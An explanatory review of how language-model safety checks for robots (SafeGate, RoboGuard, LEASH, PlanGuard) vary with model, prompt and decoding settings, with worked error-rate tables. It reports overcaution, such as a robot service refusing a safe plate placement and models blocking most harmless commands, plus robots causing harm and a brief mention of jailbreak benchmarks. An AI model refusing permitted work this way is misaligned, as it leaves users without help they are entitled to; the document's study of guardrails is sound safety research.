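# How language-model safety judgements vary across models, prompts and decoding settings, and what this means for robot guardrails

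## How a language model checks a robot's commands and plans

Some robots take orders in ordinary language. A language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word) turns a person's request into a series of steps, and the robot's motors carry them out. The model may write steps for a dangerous request as well as for a harmless one, so builders often add a guardrail, a component outside the planning model that can block, defer or change whatever it judges unsafe. In many guardrails, a language model makes that judgement. How far builders can rely on it depends on how consistent it stays when the model, its instructions or its settings change.

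*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robot carries out a request as a loop. The planner breaks the request into steps, and a translation layer converts each step into a call that the robot's software accepts. The motors and grippers act, and the sensors return the new state of the room to the planner, which corrects its plan if something went wrong. Many planners pick their steps from a fixed library of skills, such as moving to a named place or grabbing a named object. In an example from *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a request for a bottle of water from the kitchen becomes a short sequence of these skills.

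*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) includes the command "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom". A planner might produce six steps: move to the fridge, open it, grab the bottle, close the door, move to the bedroom, and hand the bottle over. A robot can do all of this without touching a wall or exceeding a force limit. But the command doesn't specify what the bottle holds or who is in the bedroom, so the same steps could deliver water to an adult or drain cleaner to a small child.

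Conventional robot safety works on quantities that an engineer can fix in advance, such as speed, force and distance from people, so it does not catch commands whose danger depends on context. Kim and colleagues point out that a physical filter cannot infer that handing over a knife is dangerous in context. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a path that avoids every collision but ends with an electronic device in water. Even "move forward", which is safe in open space, is catastrophic near a cliff or a person.

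The planner's own training is not a sufficient safeguard either. Developers put most models through alignment training, a later stage that teaches a model what to help with and what to decline, so a planner may refuse a command without any guardrail. Kim and colleagues object that this leaves no barrier between the planner's decision and the robot's motion if the training fails on an unfamiliar case. Measurements by Zhu and colleagues support this objection. They connected six current models to robot arms, set them tasks built around hazards, and counted the runs that caused harm or created a risk of it, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Without the added guardrail, the share ranged from 9.06% (about one run in eleven) for Gemini 4 Argon in simulation to 76.92% (ten runs out of thirteen) for Grok 4.7 on a physical arm. Part of the harm in the Grok runs came from unstable motion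 rather than bad judgement.

### Where a guardrail can step in

A guardrail can act before planning, on the finished plan, or before each action. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this division to compare guardrails against jailbreaks, which are instructions worded to get past a model's safety training. The division applies just as well to honest commands.

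Before planning, the guardrail has the command and whatever the robot's cameras or map show of the scene. SafeGate, built by Obi and colleagues, begins its checks at this stage. A language model receives the command, the robot's limits, a description of the surroundings and the known facts about the user. It looks for hazards in the task, the surroundings and the user's situation, and it lists missing facts, marking those critical to safety. Fixed rules, with no model involved, then authorise, reject or defer the command. The bottle command is deferred because the type of bottle and its contents are unknown, so the robot asks about them before planning.

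After the planner finishes, a guardrail can check the whole sequence of actions. It can catch faults that are not visible in the command, such as a route that carries an open bottle over a laptop or a plan that leaves the fridge open. The drawback is delay, because the block comes only after the planning time has been used.

A check before each action has the most information. The camera can show the bottle in the gripper, perhaps with its label visible, and the person in the bedroom. But the check has to run at every step, and by the time it blocks an action, the robot has already carried out part of the plan. If the check stops the robot in the bedroom doorway, for example, the robot is still holding the bottle.

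Builders can combine these positions. LEASH, the guardrail that Zhu and colleagues propose, has a gate before planning and another before each action. It also has one during long actions, just before the robot opens its gripper or pours, because a release that looked safe at the start may have become unsafe by then. At each gate, a model returns a safety score between 0 and 1, and the robot proceeds only if the score exceeds a threshold.

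A model that a builder would choose for its reasoning may be too slow for this job. When the team tried GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model, each gate call took about 20 seconds and a task needed ten or more calls, so checking added more than three minutes to runs that lasted about four minutes without it. The team switched to models that answer a preset question with a score instead of text, and the gates then added 1.66% to the average run time.

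### Prompted models, trained classifiers and hybrids

The checking model is the language model inside a guardrail that makes or informs the safety judgement. In the simplest design, it is a general-purpose model with a safety prompt, meaning written instructions that accompany every input. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) gives the model a description of a household robot, a list of safety rules, the speaker, the situation and the instruction. One rule forbids the robot from following an instruction that creates a foreseeable risk of injury to a person or an animal. The model chooses among three options, one of which is for the robot to ask the speaker what they meant; the reply then goes back to the model with the original instruction. A builder can revise such a guardrail by editing a page of text, but every sentence on that page might affect the verdicts.

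A fine-tuned classifier is an existing model trained further on labelled examples of one task, in this case recognising danger. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes one that takes an image and a proposed action and outputs whether the action is risky, the category of risk and a description of the hazard. Its training set holds 15,100 image-action pairs from 2,400 scenarios in seven risk categories, so its verdicts depend on what the people who assembled those scenarios counted as a hazard. In Wang and colleagues' tests on safe tasks, EMBGuard and one other fine-tuned classifier needed less than a second of checking per attempt at a task, while guardrails that used general-purpose models needed between about 8 and 23 seconds.

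In a hybrid guardrail, a language model interprets the situation and an ordinary program enforces the result. In SafeGate, the model proposes hazards and fixed rules make the decision. In RoboGuard, another hybrid, the model writes the rules itself. Wang and colleagues classify RoboGuard as "rule-based", which describes the enforcement accurately but can hide the language model's role in writing the rules.

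### RoboGuard, step by step

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks finished plans. Before the robot starts, a designer writes a few rules in plain language and lists the commands that the robot accepts. In the experiments, the rules were to respect privacy, avoid physically harming anyone and stay away from hazardous areas. While the robot runs, its sensors keep a map up to date. The map shows objects and regions, which regions connect, and from where the robot can reach each object. The checking model reads the rules and the map but not the user's instruction, so a cleverly worded command cannot directly influence its judgement.

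For each rule the model writes out its reasoning and then a constraint in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. One sample constraint reads:

`G(!goto(person_1))`

Here `goto(person_1)` is the robot's command for travelling to a particular person on the map, the exclamation mark means "not", and `G` means "at every point in the plan". Put together: never go to person_1. The model's recorded reason was that going there could end in a collision. Another constraint from the same scene concerns a doorway:

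`G(goto(doorway_1) -> F(!goto(doorway_1)))`

The arrow means "if … then" and `F` means "at some point from now on", so whenever the robot goes to the doorway, it must eventually do something else. RoboGuard joins all the constraints with "and" into a single formula.

No language model takes part from here on. A program converts the formula into an automaton, a set of states with arrows between them, and feeds it the plan one action at a time. Each action moves the automaton along an arrow, which may lead back to the same state. If the last action leaves it in an accepting state, the plan goes to the robot unchanged. Otherwise RoboGuard returns the safety constraints in place of the plan, and the robot has to act within them. For example, the plan `goto(kitchen)`, `goto(person_1)` fails the check if approaching the person is banned. The automaton stays in the same state after the first action,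 then moves to a rejecting state from which no later action leads back to an accepting one.

For a given formula and plan, the automaton gives the same correct answer every time, so Ravichandran and colleagues remark that the module always provides a safe plan. By "safe" they mean safe as the constraints define it, and they add that the guarantee holds only as far as the constraints match the designer's own understanding of safety in that setting. The constraints come from a language model. If two models, or one model on two occasions, write different constraints for the same room, the automaton enforces either version equally strictly, so what the module guarantees varies with the model's output.

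Their illustration shows how this can happen in a scene with a person, a drill and a doorway. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it produced the two constraints above and a ban on inspecting the drill. When it had to write constraints directly, it left out the person and banned the doorway altogether. The omission would allow a plan that drives the robot at someone, and the ban would block a plan that only takes it out of the room.

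Even the better version is less strict than it appears. The reason given for the doorway constraint is that the robot must leave immediately, but `F` requires only "eventually". The formula also refers to commands rather than positions, so a robot can satisfy it by going to the doorway and then inspecting an object while still standing there.

The map also limits which constraints the model can write. In one physical trial, the map contained no person at the start, so the model wrote no constraint about people. The ban on approaching appeared only after the sensors had added a person to the map. For the bottle command, a map that lists the bottle without its contents gives the model no basis for a constraint about the contents, and RoboGuard cannot defer and ask. The constraint `G(!goto(person_1))` might suit a patrol robot, but it would stop this robot from delivering anything to that person,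 even water.

### Counting the errors

Ravichandran and colleagues report that RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%. These percentages describe only one of the two errors a guardrail can make, which are letting an unsafe input through and blocking a safe one. Recall is the share of unsafe inputs that the guardrail blocks. The false positive rate is the share of safe inputs that it blocks. Precision is the share of blocked inputs that are unsafe. Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of all inputs that are unsafe in a given test or deployment.

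The counts in this table are invented. They describe the same guardrail on a test set where half the commands are unsafe and in a household where one command in a hundred is unsafe.

| | Test set | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe commands | 500 | 100 |
| Unsafe commands blocked | 450 | 90 |
| Safe commands | 500 | 9,900 |
| Safe commands blocked | 50 | 990 |
| Base rate | 50% | 1% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
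| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 90% | 8.3% |

The guardrail has not changed between the columns. It catches the same share of dangerous commands and blocks the same share of harmless ones, but the household supplies so many harmless ones that they swamp the blocks. The general relation takes three symbols: r for recall, f for the false positive rate and b for the base rate. Among N inputs, bN are unsafe and the guardrail blocks rbN of those; (1 − b)N are safe and it blocks f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the correct blocks by all the blocks cancels N and leaves

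precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

A builder would have to cut the false positive rate from 10% to about 0.9% to raise the household's precision to 50% at the same recall.

Published results need the same conversion. In the benchmark that Obi and colleagues built, SafeGate blocked all 100 unsafe commands and 6 of the 83 safe ones, a precision of 94.3%. More than half of those commands were unsafe. If the recall and false positive rate carried over to a home where 1% of commands were unsafe, precision would be about 12%, and roughly seven of every eight interruptions would concern a harmless command. The benchmark counts a deferral as a block because the task does not run. That convention is defensible, but it means some of the interruptions would be questions to the user rather than outright rejections.

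A guardrail's error rate also depends on whether one input is a single action or a whole task. Suppose a guardrail checks each of ten actions in a task, wrongly blocks 2% of safe actions, and makes its errors independently. It would then wrongly block at least one action in about 18% of safe tasks. Wang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by counting episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task from start to finish. Their bypass rate is the share of unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes, and their hazard success rate is the share that end in the harmful outcome. The two rates can differ widely, because a robot may get past the guardrail and then fail at the task, or replan after a block and cause the harm anyway.

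A builder can reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. Raising the threshold in LEASH, for example, blocks more unsafe actions but also more safe ones. The resulting pair of recall and false positive rate is the guardrail's operating point. Recall alone is little help in judging a guardrail, because one that blocks every action has a recall of 100%.

Both kinds of error can cause harm on a robot. In the runs without LEASH, Zhu and colleagues saw Claude Opus 5.5 drop a phone into a bowl of water and GPT-6 Astra carry a cup of milk over a power strip. Correcting the robot afterwards would not undo water damage to the phone. They also tested the Dream API, a commercial service that controls robot arms, which caused no harm in 39 simulated runs but safely completed only 28.2% of them. After the user mentioned a peanut allergy, it would not carry out a safe instruction to place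 a plate. That caution came from the service itself, but a guardrail with a high false positive rate would also leave the arm idle, which is a hazard for someone who cannot fetch their own medicine.

Stopping partway through a task can be dangerous, because the robot may be holding a knife or a hot pan. In LEASH, the only gate that can end a task is the one before planning. When a later gate blocks an action, control returns to the planner, which must either find a safer next step or stop the task.

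## What theory predicts: three ways a verdict can change

If a guardrail catches more dangerous commands after a change of model, the new model may be better at telling safe commands from unsafe ones. Or it may be no better at this but block more commands of both kinds. The two models may also be equivalent, and the difference due to chance, because a language model often picks its words partly at random. These explanations predict different patterns in test results and call for different repairs.

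### Separation and threshold

Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates how well a judge can tell two things apart from how readily it gives one of the answers. Applied to a guardrail, it treats the checking model as if it gave every command a suspicion score and blocked those that scored above a threshold. Safe commands vary in score. For example, handing over scissors looks more suspicious than handing over a sponge. In the simplest version of the theory, the scores of safe commands form a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and the scores of unsafe commands form a second curve of the same width, centred higher up. Because the curves overlap, the guardrail blocks some safe commands and allows some unsafe ones.

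Suppose the two centres are two standard deviations apart. A threshold midway between them is one standard deviation below the centre of the unsafe curve. About 84% of a normal curve lies above that point, so recall is 84%. The same threshold is one standard deviation above the centre of the safe curve, so 16% of safe commands score above it. Moving the threshold by one standard deviation in either direction gives the other two rows.

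| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation lower | 98% | 50% |
| Midway | 84% | 16% |
| One standard deviation higher | 50% | 2% |

The model is equally skilled in every row. On a test set where half the commands are unsafe, the top and bottom rows have the same accuracy, 74%, but one guardrail blocks half of the harmless commands and the other misses half of the unsafe ones.

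Researchers can also work backwards from measured rates:

separation = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

threshold position = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false positive rate)]

The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(84%) is 1, z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is −1. Separation, usually written d′, is the distance between the two centres. Threshold position, usually written c, is measured from the midpoint between them, and a negative value means that the model blocks readily. Every row of the table has a separation of 2. A guardrail with 98% recall and a false positive rate of 16% would have a separation of 3. A recall of 98% can therefore come from better separation or from a greater readiness to block, and distinguishing the two requires the false positive rate on the test's safe commands.

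*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied these formulas to 13 models, treating a refused request as the equivalent of a blocked command. Both quantities differed strongly between models, but the instructions placed before each request mainly moved the threshold. The comparison is weakest for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which responded to at most 30 requests each, against 850 for the others. A refusal is also an imperfect proxy for a safety verdict. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted a clarifying question as a non-refusal, whereas Obi and colleagues counted SafeGate's deferrals as blocks, so a model that asks many questions would look permissive under the first convention and cautious under the second.

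Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, used questions closer to a robot's work. They asked 44 openly available models whether using a given tool was wise in a given physical situation. A humidifier, for example, helps in a very dry room but does harm in a dangerously wet one, so the right answer depends on the situation as well as the tool. They used a fixed rule to compute the right answer and how much the tool would help, so all the models could be compared on the same scale.

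Skill generally rose with size within a family of models, but size did not determine the threshold. Two releases of Mistral-Small both had 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), yet the older one was too reluctant to approve a tool and the newer one too willing. A robot builder who installs the next release of the same model could therefore get a different threshold. The builder also can't measure the threshold once and rely on it elsewhere, because Dong and colleagues found almost no correlation across models between the threshold on their questions and the threshold on three of four other tests.

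When the team reversed the question to ask whether using the tool was a mistake, they found that four of the 16 models had seemed cautious mainly because they preferred the word "No". Such a model would block too much in a guardrail that asks "Is this safe?" and let too much through in one that asks "Is this dangerous?"

The two-curve picture also assumes that the curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models on factual questions and found unequal widths in all 42 conditions. Safety scores may not follow that pattern, but if they do, a change of threshold can appear in the formulas as a change of skill. Suppose the unsafe curve is one and a half times as wide as the safe one, and the centres are still two of the safe curve's standard deviations apart. The calculated separation then falls from 2.0 at the highest threshold in the table to 1.7 at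 the middle one and 1.3 at the lowest, so a model that had only lowered its threshold would seem to have become less skilled.

### How alignment training could move either one

Alignment training that rewards a model for refusing harmful requests could teach it to recognise more kinds of harm, which would increase separation. It could also make the model more likely to answer "unsafe" whatever the input, which would lower the threshold. Training that rewards helpfulness could raise the threshold again.

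Dong and colleagues showed that training can move the threshold with little change in skill. They altered a model's internal activity while it ran, so that it approved tools more readily, and then trained an unaltered copy to imitate the altered one. In four models, this moved the threshold towards approval without a significant change in skill. Qwen3-8B went from clearly too reluctant to clearly too willing, yet its accuracy rose only from 60% to 64%. When the team instead trained the same four models on correct answers, accuracy rose by 17 to 24 percentage points and the threshold moved close to the correct boundary. But the added skill did not carry over reliably to other tests. A model that has learned to recognise dangerous requests in chat may likewise have learned little about physical hazards such as hot pans.

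Training a guard model further on labelled examples can also have both effects. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) further trained Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on prompts written in Taiwan. On a local test set, recall rose from 56.4% to 94.0% and the false positive rate fell from 2.6% to 0.2%. Changing the threshold alone cannot improve both rates, so the model must have become better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones in this test set.

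The team's training examples were 7% unsafe. A version trained on a half-unsafe set had a recall of 96.2% and a false positive rate of 0.9%, which looks like a lower threshold for answering "unsafe". Training on a larger share of unsafe examples would plausibly have that effect. But the evidence is thin, because this version caught only three more unsafe prompts and blocked four more safe ones in a test of 665, and its training set was also about one-seventh the size of the other.

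A model may also contain information that it doesn't use in its answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models, trained only to predict text, with versions given further training, on the task of judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and further training reduced the separation in those answers by 0.34 on average. On a different task, judging whether negated statements were true, further training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong.

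Laubrock did not test safety judgements. If they work the same way, a model could register that a bottle holds drain cleaner and still answer "safe", and further training could fix or introduce this fault. A small amount of data may be enough to do either. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training, its answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became systematically wrong on chat messages.

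### The threshold behind a one-word verdict

When a prompt asks for a one-word verdict, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities. Let u be the score for "unsafe" and s the score for "safe", and ignore all other words. The standard conversion is

P(unsafe) = exp(u/T) / (exp(u/T) + exp(s/T))

where exp(x) is the number e raised to the power x, and T is the temperature. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(u/T), and writing d for the gap u − s, leaves

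P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

Greedy decoding takes whichever word has the higher score, so the guardrail blocks when d is above zero, or equivalently when P(unsafe) at T = 1 is above 50%. The user can't see or adjust this threshold, and the output is "safe" whether the probability of "unsafe" was 49% or 0.1%.

A builder with access to the model's probabilities can adjust the blocking threshold directly. Chu and colleagues did this by computing a suspicion score from the probability of the verdict's first word. If the model answers "safe" with a probability of 0.93, the score is 0.07. Blocking at any score above 0.1 is the same as blocking whenever d is above −2.2. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) offers this threshold as an adjustable setting. If a service returns only text, the builder can adjust the threshold only indirectly, by rewording the prompt.

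The default threshold of 0.5 can be a poor choice. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests guard models on South-East Asian languages and cultures, Llama Guard 3 and another fine-tuned classifier scored best on a combined measure of precision and recall when the threshold was near 0.1. Changing the threshold had little effect on a general-purpose model with a safety prompt, which blocked too much at most settings. Its scores may have clustered near 0 and 1, in which case changing the threshold would alter few verdicts.

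A builder also should not read the suspicion score as the chance that a command is dangerous. A model is calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, and likewise at other levels. Researchers measure miscalibration by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* that nine guard models of the time tended to be overconfident. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for judging users' requests and 11.4% for chatbots' replies.

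Some newer guards do better. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an error of 4.3% for a guard that outputs only a label. But a guard can classify well and still be overconfident. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard was among the strongest classifiers but had a high rate of wrong answers given with more than 90% confidence.

Temperature scaling can fix some of this. The builder picks the value of T that makes the formula's probabilities best match the outcomes on labelled examples. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, this cut the label-only guard's error to 1.5%. Temperature scaling cannot change a verdict made at the default threshold, because dividing d by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

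Calibration, like precision, depends on the base rate. If a score of 0.9 is well calibrated on a test set where half the commands are unsafe, the odds that a command with that score is unsafe are 9 to 1. In a household where one command in a hundred is unsafe, the odds at the same score are 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8%.

### Temperature and top-p

At temperatures above zero, the software draws the verdict at random according to the probabilities. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines a guardrail as a stochastic classifier, which assigns each input a probability of being judged safe or unsafe. The next table applies the formula to a close case and a clear one.

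| Score gap d | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy decoding | T = 1, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 100% | 62% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

The figures are the chance of the verdict "unsafe". If the close case is a dangerous command, the guardrail lets it through in 38 runs out of 100 at T = 1 and 27 out of 100 at T = 0.5. For a one-word verdict, temperature changes how often the less likely answer appears but not which answer is less likely, because that depends only on the sign of d. "Unsafe" therefore stays the more likely verdict here at every temperature.

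Greedy decoding removes sampling randomness but doesn't correct the model's errors. If the model favours allowing a dangerous command, with d at −0.5, greedy decoding allows it every time, whereas sampling at T = 1 would block it in 38 runs out of 100.

The last column of the table shows top-p truncation, another common setting. The software ranks the words by probability, keeps the shortest list whose total reaches p, and draws only from that list. With p at 0.9, "unsafe" reaches the limit alone in the clear case, so "safe" drops out. In the close case, neither word reaches 90% alone, so both stay and their odds don't change. At T = 1, a p of 0.9 removes the minority answer whenever the gap is larger than about 2.2 in either direction. Top-p therefore prevents the rare reversals on clear commands but not those on doubtful commands, where most reversals occur.

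Averages can conceal much of this noise. Sampling a verdict at temperature T is equivalent to adding a random amount to d and blocking the command if the result is above zero. Suppose the gaps for safe and unsafe commands are centred at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 3. Greedy decoding gives 84% recall and 16% false positives, as in the middle row of the first table. Sampling at T = 1 changes these to about 80% and 20%, but two runs of the same check would disagree on about 16% of the commands. A benchmark that reports only recall and the false positive rate would show a slightly worse guardrail but not the disagreement between runs.

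### When the model reasons before it answers

Many guardrails have the model write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its verdict. The simple formula then describes only the last word, which the earlier words may already have determined. To find the overall chance of "unsafe", one multiplies the probability of each line of reasoning the model might write by the chance of "unsafe" at its end, then adds up the results.

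When a model reasons before it answers, temperature can change which verdict is more common. Suppose a robot is told to bring a bottle to a person in the bedroom, and the model's reasoning can start in three ways. It has a 40% chance of starting from the bottle's unknown contents, which leads to "unsafe". It has a 35% chance of starting from the simplicity of the delivery and a 25% chance of starting from the person's request for the bottle, both of which lead to "safe". At a temperature (T) of 1, the guardrail blocks the command in 40% of runs, so "safe" is the usual verdict. Lowering the temperature favours the most probable start, so the guardrail blocks the command in 46% of runs at T = 0.5, 58% at T = 0.25, and every run under greedy decoding. Top-p can also make "unsafe" the majority verdict. At T = 1 and p = 0.7, the model no longer starts from the person's request, and the guardrail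 blocks the command in 53% of runs.

These probabilities are invented, but Cacioli asked three real models 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures to test whether changing the temperature acts like shifting a threshold. It did not, because a higher temperature could lead a model to a different answer altogether. On one set of questions, a base model's accuracy fell from 59.2% at a temperature of 0.1 to 33.6% at 2.0. The result may not carry over to guardrails, because the questions were about facts rather than safety, and a careful builder would choose a temperature far below 2.0.

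Reasoning also makes the suspicion score less useful. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that, for a guard that reasons before answering, 99.8% of the scores at the verdict were at 0 or 1. Limiting that guard to a false positive rate of 1% reduced its recall by about nine-tenths. An extreme score at the end of one line of reasoning does not mean that another run would reach the same verdict. In the bottle example, each run could end with near-total confidence even though the verdict changed between runs.

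### Why greedy decoding can still vary

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same input should always produce the same output. On shared hardware it sometimes doesn't, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. For example, if a machine that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, the result rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

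A language model performs a huge number of such additions for every word. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a server groups requests from different users into batches to save time, and that the graphics processors (the chips that do the arithmetic) split up their sums differently depending on the batch size. The scores for a robot's safety check can therefore change slightly with the number of other requests that arrive at the same time.

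*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect by running greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Accuracy on mathematics and programming tests varied across the combinations, especially for models that reason at length. Calculating with 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits than the 16-bit formats also tested, nearly eliminated the variation. Using the same model, prompt and temperature is therefore not enough to reproduce a published result exactly.

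Rounding can change a one-word verdict only when d is almost exactly zero. It has many more chances to change a verdict that follows a chain of thought, because a change to any word of the reasoning could affect the verdict. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how a tiny change can reverse the order of two nearly tied words, after which the rest of the text may diverge. If rounding had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing each word, a 300-word explanation would diverge in about 26% of runs, though many of the altered explanations might still reach the original verdict. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) found that between 5% and 12% of harmful requests still got inconsistent responses at temperature 0, and attributed this partly to rounding and partly to errors by the scoring model.

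A robot that runs its checking model on its own computer, one request at a time, avoids the variation that comes from other people's requests. Its verdicts could still change if its builder moves the model to a new processor.

### Reading experiments against the theory

The table sets out what each cause predicts if it acts alone.

| Cause | Effect on recall and false positives | Same input, repeated | Effect of adjusting the threshold |
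|---|---|---|---|
| Greater separation | Recall can rise without more false positives | Same verdict | The weaker model cannot catch up |
| Lower threshold | Both rise | Same verdict | The difference disappears |
| Sampling noise | Averages move little for a one-word verdict | Verdict changes, mostly in close cases | The changes shift to other inputs |

Changing the model or the prompt can alter all three at once. A new prompt might include a missing fact about the bottle, which would improve separation, or an instruction to block when in doubt, which would lower the threshold. If it also includes a request for reasoning, repeated runs may start to give different verdicts.

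The design of an experiment limits which causes researchers can tell apart. If they test only dangerous commands, they cannot distinguish a guardrail that recognises danger from one that labels most commands dangerous. If they run each command once, they cannot tell whether a verdict is stable or came up by chance. Repeating the test under greedy decoding on the same machine would make the results look stable, but would not show whether another temperature or server would produce the same verdicts.

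## Experiments that keep the check and change the model

Obi and colleagues built a benchmark to test SafeGate and also used it to compare two general-purpose models as the checking model. It contains 230 commands for assistive, navigation and manipulation tasks, which experts labelled safe, unsafe or ambiguous. The team gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each command with a description of the scene, and asked them to authorise it, reject it or defer to a person. SafeGate received the same inputs and used GPT-4o for its hazard analysis.

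| | Unsafe commands blocked | Safe commands blocked | Precision on the benchmark | Precision if 1 command in 100 is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 of 100 | 40 of 83 | 71.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 of 100 | 73 of 83 | 57.8% | 1.1% |
| SafeGate | 100 of 100 | 6 of 83 | 94.3% | 12.3% |

The last column applies the precision formula to a home where few commands are dangerous. Out of 10,000 commands, GPT-4o would interrupt about 4,800 harmless ones and Gemini about 8,700, while SafeGate would interrupt about 700. Few people would keep a robot that questioned or refused half of their requests.

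These counts treat a deferral as a block, which accounts for all 40 of GPT-4o's false positives and 66 of Gemini's 73. If only outright rejections counted as blocks, GPT-4o would have a recall of 89% and no false positives, and Gemini a recall of 81% and a false positive rate of 8%. The table also leaves out the ambiguous commands, for which the right response is to ask. GPT-4o deferred on 91.3% of those, Gemini on 71.7% and SafeGate on only 28.3%. Obi and colleagues argue that SafeGate could resolve some of these commands by reasoning, but a benchmark that gave more weight to asking would have favoured GPT-4o.

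It is unclear how much of the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini comes from the models themselves. Obi and colleagues mention "custom system prompts" but do not say whether both models had the same one, what temperature they ran at or how often the team repeated each command. The separation formula also gives no usable figure when recall is perfect, because z is infinite at 100%, so we cannot tell whether Gemini is a poorer judge than GPT-4o or just more willing to defer.

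The procedure around the model made as much difference as the choice of model. Switching from Gemini to GPT-4o removed 33 false positives, and placing GPT-4o inside SafeGate removed another 34. But SafeGate's developers built the test and chose the prompts for its competitors, so an outside team might find a smaller advantage.

### Newer models judging whole plans

OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models. *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2026 in a more tightly controlled comparison, using the same prompt and greedy decoding for all four. Each model received the instruction, a complete plan and a picture of the scene, and judged whether carrying out the plan would create a physical risk. One plan was to turn on a burner and then put napkins beside the stove. The test set has 1,992 plans, half of them unsafe, and experts reviewed the labels.

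The team reports accuracy and F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, instead of the two error rates. When half of the inputs are unsafe, accuracy (A) and F1 are enough to recover both:

recall = F1 × (1 − A) / (1 − F1)

false positive rate = recall + 1 − 2A

The next table shows the results, averaged over the four parts of the test set, and the separation and threshold position calculated from them. A negative threshold position again means the model blocks readily. Llama Guard 4, EMBGuard and PlanGuard are classifiers trained for safety judgements; the other four are general-purpose models.

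| Checking model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Separation | Threshold position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 68% | 9% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 76% | 13% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 81% | 82% | 19% | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 86% | 27% | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 19% | 5% | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| EMBGuard-2B | 61% | 87% | 65% | 0.7 | −0.7 |
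| PlanGuard-2B | 87% | 87% | 13% | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The four general-purpose models come from three companies, yet they were almost equally good at telling safe plans from unsafe ones. They differed in how readily they blocked plans. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 would raise the share of dangerous plans caught from 68% to 86%, but it would also triple the number of safe plans blocked and leave accuracy at 80%. A different threshold might bring either model close to the other's results, so Opus's higher recall alone doesn't show that it is better at judging physical danger.

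Llama Guard 4 and EMBGuard have almost the same separation in the table, although they err in opposite directions. Llama Guard 4 moderates content, and it let most dangerous plans through because plans such as putting napkins near a stove contain nothing offensive or criminal. EMBGuard judges single actions. Chen and colleagues ran it on every step and blocked the plan if it flagged any step, so its false alarms accumulated. Its 65% false-alarm rate is therefore a poor guide to how often it would block a single safe action.

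PlanGuard, the team's own classifier, has the best separation, but its training plans came from the same process as the test plans. It was 89.6% accurate on familiar kinds of plan and 84.8% accurate on types of hazard that the team kept out of training.

### Guard models on text

There are many more comparisons of guard models that screen text for chatbots, and a robot builder might be tempted to pick a guardrail from these rankings.

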